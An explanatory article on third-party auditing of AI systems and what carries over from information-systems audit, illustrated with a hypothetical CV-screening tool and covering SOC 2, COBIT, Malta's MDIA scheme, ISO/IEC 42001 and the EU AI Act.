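# Third-party auditing of AI systems and its relation to information-systems audit

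## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

In a third-party audit of an AI system, an independent body examines the system, or the organisation responsible for it, and compares what it finds with criteria fixed in advance. The purpose is to determine whether someone who did not build the system can rely on what the builder says about it. ISO 19011, the international guideline on auditing, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far it satisfies the audit criteria. ANSI, the American standards institute, uses this definition to explain audits to companies.

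In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders wanted a check on the professional managers who ran their companies. Safety auditing has its roots in nineteenth-century factories. Safety auditors compare a business's practices with its stated policies and the law.

People who buy or depend on an AI system are in much the same position as those shareholders. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made an early case for giving independent auditors secure access to a developer's private information to check its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give two reasons for not leaving this checking to the companies that build the most capable models. A developer may fail to foresee the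 risks its product creates for others, and its safety staff work under commercial pressure to approve a release on time. Publishing more information would help only in part, since many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### The system under examination

A hypothetical firm with 40 people working on AI makes a tool that screens CVs. It sells the tool to other employers and also uses it for its own hiring. The tool scores each application against the vacancy and gives recruiters a ranked list, marking everyone below a cut-off as "not recommended". The recruiters then choose whom to interview. Applicants and employers thinking of buying the tool have good reason to care how it arrives at its scores, but neither group can examine its internal workings.

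In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, so an auditor who reads the code can find a condition that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate this with a spam filter, which learns patterns from e-mails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam" and applies those patterns to new mail. The CV tool learns in the same way. The firm collects past applications, each labelled with whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview, and a training program adjusts the model's numerical settings until its scores fit those labels closely. If past recruiters tended to pass over people with career breaks, the model will probably do so too, even though its code contains no rule about career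 breaks.

Training produces the model, which in this case is the component that turns the text of a CV into a score. The system is the model together with everything that makes it usable, such as the software that extracts text from an uploaded file, the cut-off score and the recruiter's screen. Likewise, under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

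The boundary between model and system is less clear in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents, traces most official definitions to the OECD's and finds that successive revisions made the ambiguity worse. This makes it hard to determine who has which obligations. For example, an employer that buys the CV tool and raises the cut-off has changed the system but not the model. An auditor must establish who made that change before recording a failure against anyone.

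Testing the model alone can also miss faults elsewhere in the system. If the text extraction drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV, the applicant gets a low score even though the model is working as trained. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI auditing and found that many equated a model's accuracy with a system's performance. One study in their sample was intended to audit systems that classify melanomas but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases the model catches.

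### Who the auditor is

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party audit the organisation examines itself. For example, the CV firm's own staff, or consultants acting for it, check the tool for the firm's purposes. A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, such as an employer that inspects the firm before signing a contract. A third-party audit comes from an independent body. The ISO note that the EU Agency for Railways reproduces gives government agencies and organisations that certify conformity as examples. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), adds that the body must be independent of user interests as well as of the provider, which means that a customer's audit of the CV firm could not count as third-party.

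These definitions don't specify who pays the auditor, and several authors think payment matters enough to change the terms. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an independent auditor "external" if the organisation hires it, and reserve "third-party" for those it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired auditors, including the big accountancy firms, as second-party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, keep the conventional classes but point out that a paid consultant may be a "third party" without providing "external" oversight. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classifies outsiders by their access, and calls an examination by someone with no more access than an ordinary user a "black box audit".

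The dispute behind the labels concerns auditors' independence and their access to information. Raji and colleagues argue that a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work, and they cite the conflicted reporting on the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a company that sells AI hiring tools. But outsiders who examine AI products have struggled to obtain confidential information, whereas every audit scheme the paper surveyed in other fields, from financial statements to nursing homes, gave auditors some way to get it. A journalist independent of the CV firm can test its tool from outside but has no right to see the training data or the minutes of the meeting that approved the tool's release.

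"Third-party" here means independent of the organisation examined, even if that organisation pays for the audit. Standards bodies and certification bodies use the term this way. The definition does not settle whether the fee influences the auditor's judgement.

### Who vouches for the auditor

An employer who receives a certificate from the CV firm may never have heard of the body that issued it, and a chain of organisations exists to deal with this problem.

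Certification begins with a standard-setter, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes the requirements. The main standard for AI management is ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body audits the firm against those requirements and, if satisfied, issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or JAB in Japan, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. Customers, applicants, insurers and perhaps courts rely on the certificate.

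Accreditation bodies also need a reason to trust one another. According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the organisation of that name (Global ACI) took over on 1 January 2026 from the two bodies that had coordinated accreditation, one for certification and one for laboratories. It runs an arrangement under which its members recognise accredited results across borders (Global ACI, 2026). UKAS describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". In principle, a Japanese employer could accept a certificate from a British certification body without commissioning a second audit of the CV firm.

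The accreditation body assesses the certification body but does not itself assess the CV tool, and the standard-setter does no auditing. Anyone who relies on the certificate therefore also relies on the choice of standard, and a sound audit against an undemanding standard is worth little. Mökander draws a related lesson from safety auditing, that an audit is only as strong as the institutions behind it, and judged in 2023 that AI did not yet have institutions of comparable rigour.

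### System or organisation

An auditor can examine the AI system itself or the controls of the organisation behind it, meaning the rules, checks and technical measures intended to prevent or detect failures. Mökander calls the first approach technology-oriented and the second process-oriented. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), by a University of Tokyo study group that included practitioners from Deloitte, applies the distinction to an AI service that makes hiring decisions from applications and recorded interviews. An audit of the system would cover the trained model and its design documents, the historical personnel data used for training, the servers, the cameras that record the interviews, and whether the company tells job seekers that it uses AI.

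An audit of the organisation would examine three groups of people. Management should have a policy on the use of AI and a training programme that is actually carried out. The human resources department, if it prepares the training data, should have criteria for labelling and more than one person checking the labels. The developers should release only versions that meet the company's accuracy threshold. Where one company both builds and uses the service, Ema and colleagues would have the auditor examine it in both roles. For the CV firm, the auditor would look at how its engineers produce the scores and how its recruiters use them.

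A company can have good controls and a faulty AI system, or the reverse. The CV firm could follow all its procedures and still sell a tool that ranks women too low, because no procedure required a test for that. Or the tool could do well on the day of the audit while nothing prevents an engineer from replacing the model the next morning. Ema and colleagues warn that an audit will disappoint somebody unless the parties agree beforehand whether it covers the controls or the system. They expect that technical obstacles will sometimes rule out auditing the system, so the auditor can give assurance only about the controls, while the public may suppose that the auditor has vouched for an AI that is always right. Brundage and colleagues describe a closely related mistake, "abstraction error", which is treating an examination of one part as enough to judge the risk of the whole.

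### Audit and evaluation

Suppose someone runs 100 applications from women and 100 comparable ones from men through the CV tool, and it recommends 30 of the women and 40 of the men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Measuring this ratio without judging whether it is acceptable is an evaluation. If the audit criteria require a ratio of at least 0.8, the auditor has to report the result as a failure. The criterion can also be the firm's own claim. If the firm advertises that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters nine times out of ten, the auditor can check that figure, which Brundage and colleagues call verification. In their scheme, an audit may use both evaluation and verification, but its purpose is to provide assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

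Researchers often use the word "audit" more loosely. In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment, and Mökander describes a well-known one on hiring. For a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, putting white-sounding names on some and black-sounding names on similar ones. The résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. The study measured discrimination effectively, and an auditor could use its method to test the CV tool. However, it did not aim to determine whether any particular employer met a stated requirement.

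Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on AI auditing and concluded that the audits described resemble evaluations more than formal audits. They used three conditions from aerospace auditing: an independent external auditor, a systematic process under a standard or certification scheme, and tests at the same level as the fault under investigation. The documents, all chosen because they looked beyond the model, readily met the last condition but mostly failed the other two. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and about two thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one. The sample came largely from academic databases and excluded the ISO standards, so the finding reflects what researchers publish more than what certification bodies do.

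### Three ways of gathering evidence

Third-party auditors of AI have three main sources of evidence, all with counterparts in information-systems audit, the older practice of examining an organisation's computer systems and the controls around them. In document review, auditors read policies, design specifications and test records, which can show what the firm decided and why, including choices that left no visible trace in the finished system. In predictive testing, they run the system on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with known outcomes or a stated criterion, which shows how the system behaves regardless of how the documents describe it. In on-site inspection, which can be done in person or remotely, they conduct interviews, observe work, and examine records and systems where people build or run the AI, to check whether those people follow the prescribed procedures.

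Cen and Alur think any auditor should at least be able to query a system, because the auditor can attribute the resulting evidence to the system with certainty. They concede that an auditor cannot learn from such tests what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice. At the CV firm, a written procedure might require recruiters to read every application that the tool marks "not recommended". An auditor could establish by testing that the tool marks applicants with career breaks this way more often than others. But to find out whether recruiters open those applications, someone would have to watch them work or check the access logs.

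## Which information-systems audit procedures carry over to AI

Companies kept their accounts on computers for decades before they used machine learning, and information-systems audit developed because auditors needed ways to rely on figures that no clerk had calculated. Japan's economy ministry first issued standards for it in 1985 and had revised them four times by 2023, according to Ema and colleagues. Information-systems audit already covers some AI. Japan had no law in 2023 requiring audits of AI as such, but if a company used an AI system to prepare its financial statements, the statutory audit included that system, and the auditor had to examine the controls around it if they mattered to the accounts.

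### How an information-systems auditor works

Suppose the CV firm also sells an older filter that a programmer wrote by hand. When an employer advertises a driving job, the filter rejects every application that does not list a driving licence. Auditors call a check like this an application control, because it is part of one program. This control runs automatically, but others need a person, such as a recruiter who reviews the rejected applications once a week and reinstates any that the filter misread.

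General IT controls support every program the firm runs. They cover access (who can alter a program or its data, and whether people who leave lose their accounts), changes (whether someone other than the author tests and approves a new version before it goes live), operations (backups, failed jobs, incidents) and the development of new systems. Auditors usually look at them early, since a weakness in them undermines whatever depends on them. If any engineer can edit the live filter, a test showing that the licence rule worked on one day is weak evidence that it worked on other days.

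Auditors use published frameworks to work out which controls a company should have. The COSO framework covers internal control across the whole company. It is named after the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, an American group of accounting and auditing bodies, and has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. COBIT, published by ISACA, the international association of IT auditors, covers information technology. Its 2019 edition has 40 objectives, including the management of IT changes, vendors, data and security. ISACA's white paper for IT auditors, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), suggests turning the relevant objectives into a risk and control matrix, which lists each risk next to the controls that address it. For the licence filter, one row might pair the risk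 "an engineer changes the rule without approval" with the control "only the release manager can install a new version".

The auditor then judges each control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would prevent or detect the failure if everyone followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether it worked in practice over a period. A weekly review of rejected applications by the engineer who wrote the filter is badly designed, however diligently the engineer does it. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single item through the whole process. At the CV firm, the auditor might follow one application from upload to rejection letter, asking at each step who does what and looking at the screens and records. A walkthrough shows whether the auditor has understood the process and whether the controls exist, but it is weak evidence of how the controls worked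 during the rest of the year.

To check whether a firm properly approved changes to its software, the auditor tests a sample. Suppose the firm made several hundred changes last year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds a proper approval for every one. If one change in ten had lacked approval, the chance of drawing 25 clean ones would be 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that lapses were rarer than that. But if one change in fifty had lacked approval, the chance would be about 60%, so a clean sample of 25 can't rule out occasional lapses.

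A firm with hundreds of customers cannot let each of them send in an auditor, so many software companies give customers a SOC 2 report instead. The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accountant reports on them using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria for security are compulsory, and the company can add those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and also includes the auditor's tests of whether the controls operated effectively. An employer with a Type 1 report dated 30 June knows that the CV firm had a sensible approval rule on that day, but needs a Type 2 report to know whether staff followed it during the preceding year.

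### Testing an automated control once

The auditor has to sample the recruiter's weekly reviews because people forget, go on holiday and get tired. For the licence filter, the auditor only has to submit two applications for a driving job, one with a licence and one without. If the filter accepts the first and rejects the second, the auditor may conclude that it handled all of the year's applications correctly, even if there were 200,000.

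This conclusion follows because the rule gave the right answers on the day of the test, the program has one instruction that handles every application without a licence, and nobody altered that instruction during the year. The auditor cannot see the last point in the test, so evidence for it comes from the general IT controls. The auditor samples changes, checks who had permission to install new versions and looks at when the program file last changed. In audits of financial reporting, auditors sometimes extend this reasoning over several years, which they call benchmarking. They test the control thoroughly once and in later years check mainly that the program is still the same.

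If the change controls are poor, the test result holds only for the day the auditor ran the test. The auditor would have to repeat it on other dates or review the filter's actual decisions. Sound general controls make it practical to audit a program that makes thousands of decisions a day.

The reasoning assumes that the software has a written specification, gives the same output for the same input, and changes only through approved releases. It also assumes that the auditor knows where the system begins and ends, and that a wrong output can be traced to a fault in the code. Plenty of conventional software fails to meet at least one of these assumptions, but AI systems fail to meet more of them, and some kinds of AI system fail to meet many more than others.

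### Where AI systems break the assumptions

| Assumption | Frozen model with fixed settings | Retrained model | Generative model hosted by a supplier | What the auditor can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has written down the correct output | Fails for the model, holds for the software around it | As for a frozen model | As for a frozen model | Test against measurable criteria agreed in advance |
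| The same input gives the same output | Holds, but similar inputs may get different treatment | Holds between retrainings | Often fails | Run many cases, and repeat each one where outputs vary |
| Only approved releases change the system | Holds if the firm controls the model file and settings | Holds if each retraining counts as a release, fails if the model learns in use | Depends on what the supplier discloses | Extend change control to models, data and settings |
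| The system has known boundaries | Mostly holds | Weaker, because new data keeps arriving | Fails in part | List the components and obtain suppliers' audit reports |
| A fault leads back to the code | Fails, except for very simple models | Fails, and the cause may lie in an earlier version | Fails, and the auditor usually cannot see the model | Keep logs and compare outputs across cases |

In a conventional systems audit, as Ema and colleagues describe it, the business requirements define the correct answer and the auditor checks whether the program produces it. The licence filter has such a requirement, but no document states what score the learned tool should give a particular CV, even if the model is frozen. If someone could write a rule for every CV, the firm would not need machine learning.

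The auditor can test against measurable criteria instead. For an AI hiring service, Ema and colleagues expect that an auditor could confirm that each performance indicator lies within a threshold set beforehand, and that the results meet a definition of fairness agreed on by the auditor and management. The audit's outcome then depends a good deal on who chose the thresholds. Fairness to individuals means treating similar applicants alike, while fairness to groups compares, for instance, men and women as a whole, and the usual indicators for these were not designed to be satisfied together. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because an employer can see later whether the people it hired did well but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

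A frozen model gives the same output for the same input, so if the auditor submits one CV twice, the scores will match apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. But repeatability alone doesn't make a single test sufficient. One test is enough for the licence filter because the same instruction handles every application without a licence. The learned model contains no such instruction. A different job title or paragraph order may change the score, and a sensible score for one nurse's CV is little evidence about the next nurse's. The auditor therefore has to run many cases, and how many depends on the claim under test.

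A single test is still enough for the ordinary software around the model. If the tool marks every score below 60 as "not recommended", the auditor can try scores of 59, 60 and 61 and rely on the firm's change controls for the rest of the year.

The output of generative models, which produce text or images, is usually partly random. If the firm used one to summarise each applicant, the same CV could produce a flattering summary on one run and a lukewarm one on the next. The auditor can ask the firm to fix the settings that govern this randomness, or run each case several times and report the spread. Ema and colleagues also point to randomness in training, which means the same training method can produce different models. Test results therefore apply only to the model file that was tested, and the auditor should record which one it was.

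Change control developed around code. The CV firm can retrain its model on last month's applications without changing any code, so a change log that covers only code won't record the retraining. Change control still works if the firm treats every retrained model as a new release, with tests and an approval. The auditor can then sample retrainings as they would code changes. They can also compare hashes, short strings computed from a file's contents, to check whether the model in use in December is the one they tested in March.

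A model that keeps learning from each application while in use breaks the assumption altogether. Ema and colleagues note that its answer to the same input may change after further learning, and that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from learning or from a bug. The auditor can ask the firm to keep dated copies of the model and run the same test cases through each copy. Even a frozen model can become less accurate as the applications change. Change controls won't detect this, so the firm has to monitor the tool's accuracy.

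Conventional software also depends on outside suppliers, and IT auditors have procedures for this. A SOC 2 report can include a supplier's controls or explicitly exclude them, in which case the customer asks the supplier for a separate report. It can also list controls that the customer must operate, such as each employer restricting who can change the CV tool's cut-off. These arrangements are harder to apply to AI. Ema and colleagues mention software vendors and their subcontractors, external code libraries, and the people who collect and label training data, and they expect contracts and disputes over cost to make it difficult to audit them all. ISACA warned in 2018 that outsourcing would spread a company's understanding of its AI across tiers of suppliers, and that some of it might eventually be lost.

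A model that the CV firm trained and froze itself is the easiest to audit. A tool that runs on another company's language model is harder to audit and more fragile. Davis and colleagues cite Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. An auditor can at least list the components, collect the suppliers' reports, check whether contracts require notice of changes, and state what the audit left out. Researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product, partly because they could not get access to other tools.

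The fifth assumption is that a fault can be traced to an error in the code. Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, cite a bug in a trading algorithm that cost the Knight Capital Group 460 million dollars in less than an hour in 2012. An engineer can find and correct such a bug, but a learned system can go wrong without containing one. They give the example of a program that identifies dog breeds but never checks that the picture shows a dog, so it may assign a cat to a breed. Similarly, if the CV tool marks down people with career breaks, there is no faulty line of code for the auditor to cite. Disclosing the code and the model's numerical settings may not help much, since Ema and colleagues expect the formulas to be too complex for a full assessment. A scoring formula with ten weights is an exception, because an auditor can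 read it directly.

COBIT offers a partial substitute. Under one of its practices, DSS06.05, a company should be able to trace business information to the event it came from and to the people accountable for it. ISACA suggested that auditors could use this practice to ensure that audit trails give the reason for every AI decision. That seems too hopeful for a learned model. A good log can show which CV came in, which version of the model scored it, what the score was and which recruiter acted on it, but not why the model gave that score. The auditor can learn something about the reason by changing one detail of the CV and having the model score it again.

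### General controls for an AI system

General IT controls carry over better than the single test, if the firm widens them. Access controls have to protect the training data as well as the code, because someone who can alter the labels can alter the model's behaviour. Ema and colleagues include preventing and detecting attacks on training data among the security questions for an AI audit. Change controls have to cover the model file, the data, the labels and settings such as the cut-off. Operations staff who watch for failed jobs also need to watch the model's accuracy, which can fall while every job runs normally.

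Controls over development need the largest adjustment. External system auditors usually arrive after a new system has gone live. Ema and colleagues think that with AI, auditors may have to examine the planning stage and the proof of concept, the small trial before full development, because it may be doubtful whether the company should have built the system at all. At the CV firm, the auditor would ask what the trial showed and who decided the results were good enough to proceed.

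Some official guidance now sets out general controls that apply to both AI and other technology. The *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023), from Malta's technology regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), gives detailed instructions on logging. Applicants for the higher levels of assessment must identify the data and events that their logs record and justify any important omission. They must also explain how they protect the logs from tampering, how long they keep them and who can read them. The same instructions apply to cloud services and ordinary software, and an experienced IT auditor would find them familiar.

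### Whether IT auditors should examine the algorithm

ISACA's 2018 paper argued that IT auditors should examine how a company governs its AI and how the AI connects to other systems, and leave the algorithms to model specialists, although a basic understanding of algorithms would help. On this view, the "black box" problem mostly disappears, because it arises only if one expects IT auditors to audit algorithms. ISACA compared AI to cloud computing, which auditors first approached by checking whether controls and governance structures were in place and working, rather than testing every communication protocol in depth. Because standards specific to AI were lacking, ISACA recommended adapting COBIT and existing law.

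This approach has merit because it keeps auditors to work they can do competently and matches how large banks already operate. ISACA cited guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, under which banks have specialists validate their models. An auditor can then check that the validation took place and that management acted on it. But the CV firm has 40 people working on AI and may have nobody independent enough to validate the model, so the algorithm could go unexamined if the auditor leaves it to specialists. The comparison with the cloud also slightly overstates the similarity, because thousands of companies use the same communication protocols and would notice if they failed, whereas only the CV firm and its customers use its model.

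In 2023, Ema and colleagues in a University of Tokyo study group found that the criteria used for SOC 2 reports could cover security and privacy to a certain extent. They expected auditors to keep using COSO and COBIT for an organisation's internal controls. However, they did not think existing criteria could cover everything an AI audit might have to establish, which in their list also included fairness, transparency and safety. As of September 2023, they knew of no standard procedures for AI audits, so auditors had to design their own and then judge the results.

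The two positions are closer than they look, because ISACA was advising IT auditors on their own part of the work, while the Tokyo group was asking what the whole audit requires. The Tokyo group, too, doubted that one person would have all the necessary skills. It proposed using a team or, as in financial audit, having the auditor engage an outside expert and use the expert's work. ISACA's division of labour is reasonable for an audit of the organisation's controls. But the Tokyo group is right that governance evidence will not be enough for an opinion on whether the CV tool treats applicants fairly, and somebody on the audit team has to test the model.

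In 2018 ISACA thought that good technology auditors probably already had enough skill to assess AI in a company. In 2025 it introduced a separate credential, Advanced in AI Audit, which it now lists alongside one in AI security management and a trial version of one in AI risk. The new credential suggests that ISACA now thinks auditors have more to learn, although it still distributes the 2018 paper, with its advice that auditors need not audit algorithms.

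### Malta's certification scheme

Malta based its national AI certification scheme on systems audit. In 2018 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) began offering voluntary certification for blockchain systems. By May 2019, systems audits were compulsory for businesses seeking a licence under Malta's virtual financial assets law and for anyone seeking the voluntary certificate, according to The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019). When the MDIA approved its first auditors, it set out the scheme's five principles, which closely match the SOC 2 criteria: security, processing integrity, availability, confidentiality and the protection of personal data. In October 2019 the authority extended certification to AI, and its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) presented this as the world's first national AI certification programme.

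Ellul and colleagues describe the certification process as insiders. Three of the six held senior posts at the authority, and two worked for KPMG, one of the approved audit firms. An applicant submitted a "blueprint" explaining what the system did, which AI techniques it used, how accurate it should be and how the applicant was dealing with risks such as bias in the data. The authority checked the applicant's background, then let the applicant appoint an approved systems auditor, whose team had to include specialists in IT audit, cybersecurity and AI. The auditor worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, and reported to the authority, which decided whether to issue the certificate.

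The terms Type 1 and Type 2 came from systems audit, but their meanings changed slightly. A Type 1 audit, normally the first, focused on whether the system worked correctly. A Type 2 audit renewed that assurance using live data and operating records from a period. The applicant needed another audit after every material change, and at least every two years.

Several parts of the scheme addressed the assumptions that do not hold for AI. The blueprint gave the auditor a written, though general, specification, and its plain English description prevailed in law if the certified system later behaved differently. A component called the harness monitored inputs and outputs and dealt with any outside declared limits. A separate "forensic node" recorded inputs, outputs and any data that might help explain them. The applicant also had to appoint a technical administrator who could stop the system and,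 for example, return it to an earlier version of the model. Another 63 controls covered ethical principles such as fairness and human autonomy, and the applicant had to justify omitting any control.

All this would have given an auditor of the CV tool much more to work with than a standard SOC 2 report. The examination of the software itself was weaker. Ellul and colleagues say it consisted primarily of reviewing the code against the blueprint. A code review could confirm that the firm used the training method it had declared, but it could not show how the trained model scored women or people with career breaks. That evidence had to come from tests and from the forensic node's records, which would contain little at a first audit.

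After a review of the original scheme, the authority consulted on a risk-based approach, according to *AI Certification Programme*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The revised framework of December 2023 treats AI as one of five technical domains and has four levels, from a self-assessment questionnaire to a full ISAE 3000 audit. Only the full audit leads to a certificate. At the two highest levels, Type 1 now means an assessment of the design and implementation of controls, and Type 2 also covers their operating effectiveness, which restores the terms' usual meanings. The systems auditor no longer has to carry out security testing, and the applicant now needs a technical administrator only if the authority requires one.

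Applicants for recognition also choose which of five types of control the assessment will cover: accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy. Fairness is not one of them, although MDIA can add objectives for a particular system. The CV firm could therefore apply for an assessment of only confidentiality and availability, and unless MDIA objected, recognition would not cover how the tool treats job applicants. MDIA says that recognition does not guarantee that a system won't fail.

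The supply of auditors has shrunk. Applicants could once choose from five certified firms, which MDIA named as PricewaterhouseCoopers, KPMG, BDO Technology Advisory, STIS Group and Fact Technologies. By mid-2026, MDIA's *System Auditors* list had only one firm, RNG Labs International. There are slightly more individual technical experts, who carry out the less demanding assessments. MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025 records two new approvals and six renewals. It is unclear why the larger firms left the list. Weak demand is one possible explanation, as Ema and colleagues had observed in Japan that companies have little reason to pay for an AI audit that no law requires.

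MDIA began by inviting companies to apply for certificates, and its *Legislation* page confirms that recognition in Malta remains voluntary. The authority's main work on AI is now under the EU AI Act. It is the country's lead market surveillance authority for the Act, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. It also handles the designation of the bodies that will assess conformity with the Act.

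### The state of research on methods

Researchers have proposed many ways of auditing AI systems without settling on one. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, 77 from their own collection and the rest from a November 2024 search of six databases. Only 58 met their criteria. Of these, 65.5% were proposals, and hardly any cited an established standard.

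The 58 documents contained more than 28 distinct approaches and set out to assess 33 qualities. Each document covered seven qualities on average, and one covered 18. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did often left out the auditor's qualifications or position. An accountant preparing a SOC 2 report works from published criteria, so a customer can compare two suppliers' reports. A customer could not compare two audits from this literature that way, even if both concerned hiring tools, the subject of about one document in eight. The search is now two years old and misses practitioners' work since then, including ISACA's credential.

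Access also shaped many of the methods. Davis and colleagues suspect that so many of the audits were internal partly because only insiders could access the data and the model's settings. They quote Mökander and two co-authors as saying that IT auditors have full access to material on how a company operates and performs.

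## Choosing what is to be certified and against which standard

An audit needs criteria, and the firm that orders the audit usually has some say in them. The CV firm also has to decide whether to ask a certification body to certify the screening tool itself or the way the firm manages AI. Buyers easily confuse the two kinds of certificate.

### Management systems and products

When a certification body certifies a management system, it states that an organisation's policies, roles and processes meet a named standard within a named scope. The auditors examine the organisation's AI products mainly as evidence of how those processes work. If the standard requires testing before release, they check that the CV firm has a testing procedure and, for a few releases, that its engineers followed it and somebody acted on the results. They don't have to decide whether the tool is accurate enough.

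A certification body that certifies a product states that a particular version of it met particular requirements. For a manufactured product such as a lamp, the certifier might test a few units from the production line and then visit the factory periodically to check that later units are the same. All copies of a software release are identical, so there is no need to sample them, but the firm may release a new version every month. A product certificate for the CV tool is therefore of little use unless it identifies the version, including the model file.

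ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for those that certify products. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not let clients put its mark on a product or use the mark in any way that suggests the product meets a standard. A CV-ranking firm with a certified management system could print the mark on its letterhead but not on the screen where recruiters see the ranked list.

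An employer who reads "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure may wrongly assume that an independent auditor has checked whether the tool ranks women too low. The employer may also assume that the certificate covers the whole vendor, when the vendor may have limited the scope to its development department and left out its own recruiters. With a product certificate, the buyer may wrongly assume that the certified version is the one now on sale, or that the criteria included fairness when they covered only security.

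### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so the CV firm could have both its engineers and its recruiters audited under it. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a firm that already holds one of those certificates can reuse many of its procedures.

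The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the firm to determine its role in relation to AI, who has an interest in what it does (including job applicants) and what the management system covers. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy and for assigning duties. Clause 6 covers planning, including risks, impacts and objectives, and clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and documents. Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out its plans and repeat its assessments at set intervals or when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the firm to correct failures and keep improving the system.

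Clause 6 requires two assessments. In the risk assessment, the firm identifies what could prevent it from meeting its AI objectives, estimates the likelihood and consequences, and compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The impact assessment covers how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. If the CV tool marks down career breaks, the risk assessment might record possible lawsuits and lost customers. The impact assessment should record that every employer that uses the tool could turn away a parent returning to work. The firm must consider the impact assessment in its risk assessment, but the standard sets no limit on how much harm is acceptable.

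Annex A of the standard then lists 38 controls under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | Example at the CV firm |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy that management reviews |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for engineers to report concerns about the tool |
| Resources | 5 | A record of the data, software, computers and staff the tool depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | An account of what a wrong rejection does to an applicant |
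| System life cycle | 9 | Tests before release, monitoring afterwards and event logs |
| Data | 5 | A record of where past applications came from and how staff prepared them |
| Information for others | 4 | Instructions for recruiters and notices to customers after an incident |
| Use of AI | 3 | Checks that the firm's own recruiters use the tool only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A written division of duties between the firm and employers who buy the tool |

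The firm decides which controls it needs to treat its risks and does not have to adopt all 38 in Annex A. It compares its choice with the annex to make sure it has overlooked nothing, and adds controls of its own if necessary. It records the result in the statement of applicability, with its reasons for including or excluding each control. If it buys no data, models or software services for the tool, it could reasonably exclude the control on suppliers, but the auditor should object if it excluded the one on data quality.

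IT auditors will know the statement of applicability from ISO/IEC 27001, and auditing against it works in much the same way. Many of the controls, however, let the firm set the level of performance. The control on data quality, for example, requires the firm to define its data requirements and make sure that the data meet them, but it sets no limit on the share of interview labels that may be wrong. A firm with lax requirements could meet them easily, and an auditor who thought them too lax would have to argue from the risk and impact assessments. Customers who want to know what the certificate covers should therefore also ask for the statement of applicability, which firms don't normally publish.

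### Who may assess themselves under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment of every high-risk AI system before the provider, usually the company that developed it, puts it on the market. High-risk systems fall into two main groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates comes under employment. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but it never exempts systems that profile people, as the CV tool does.

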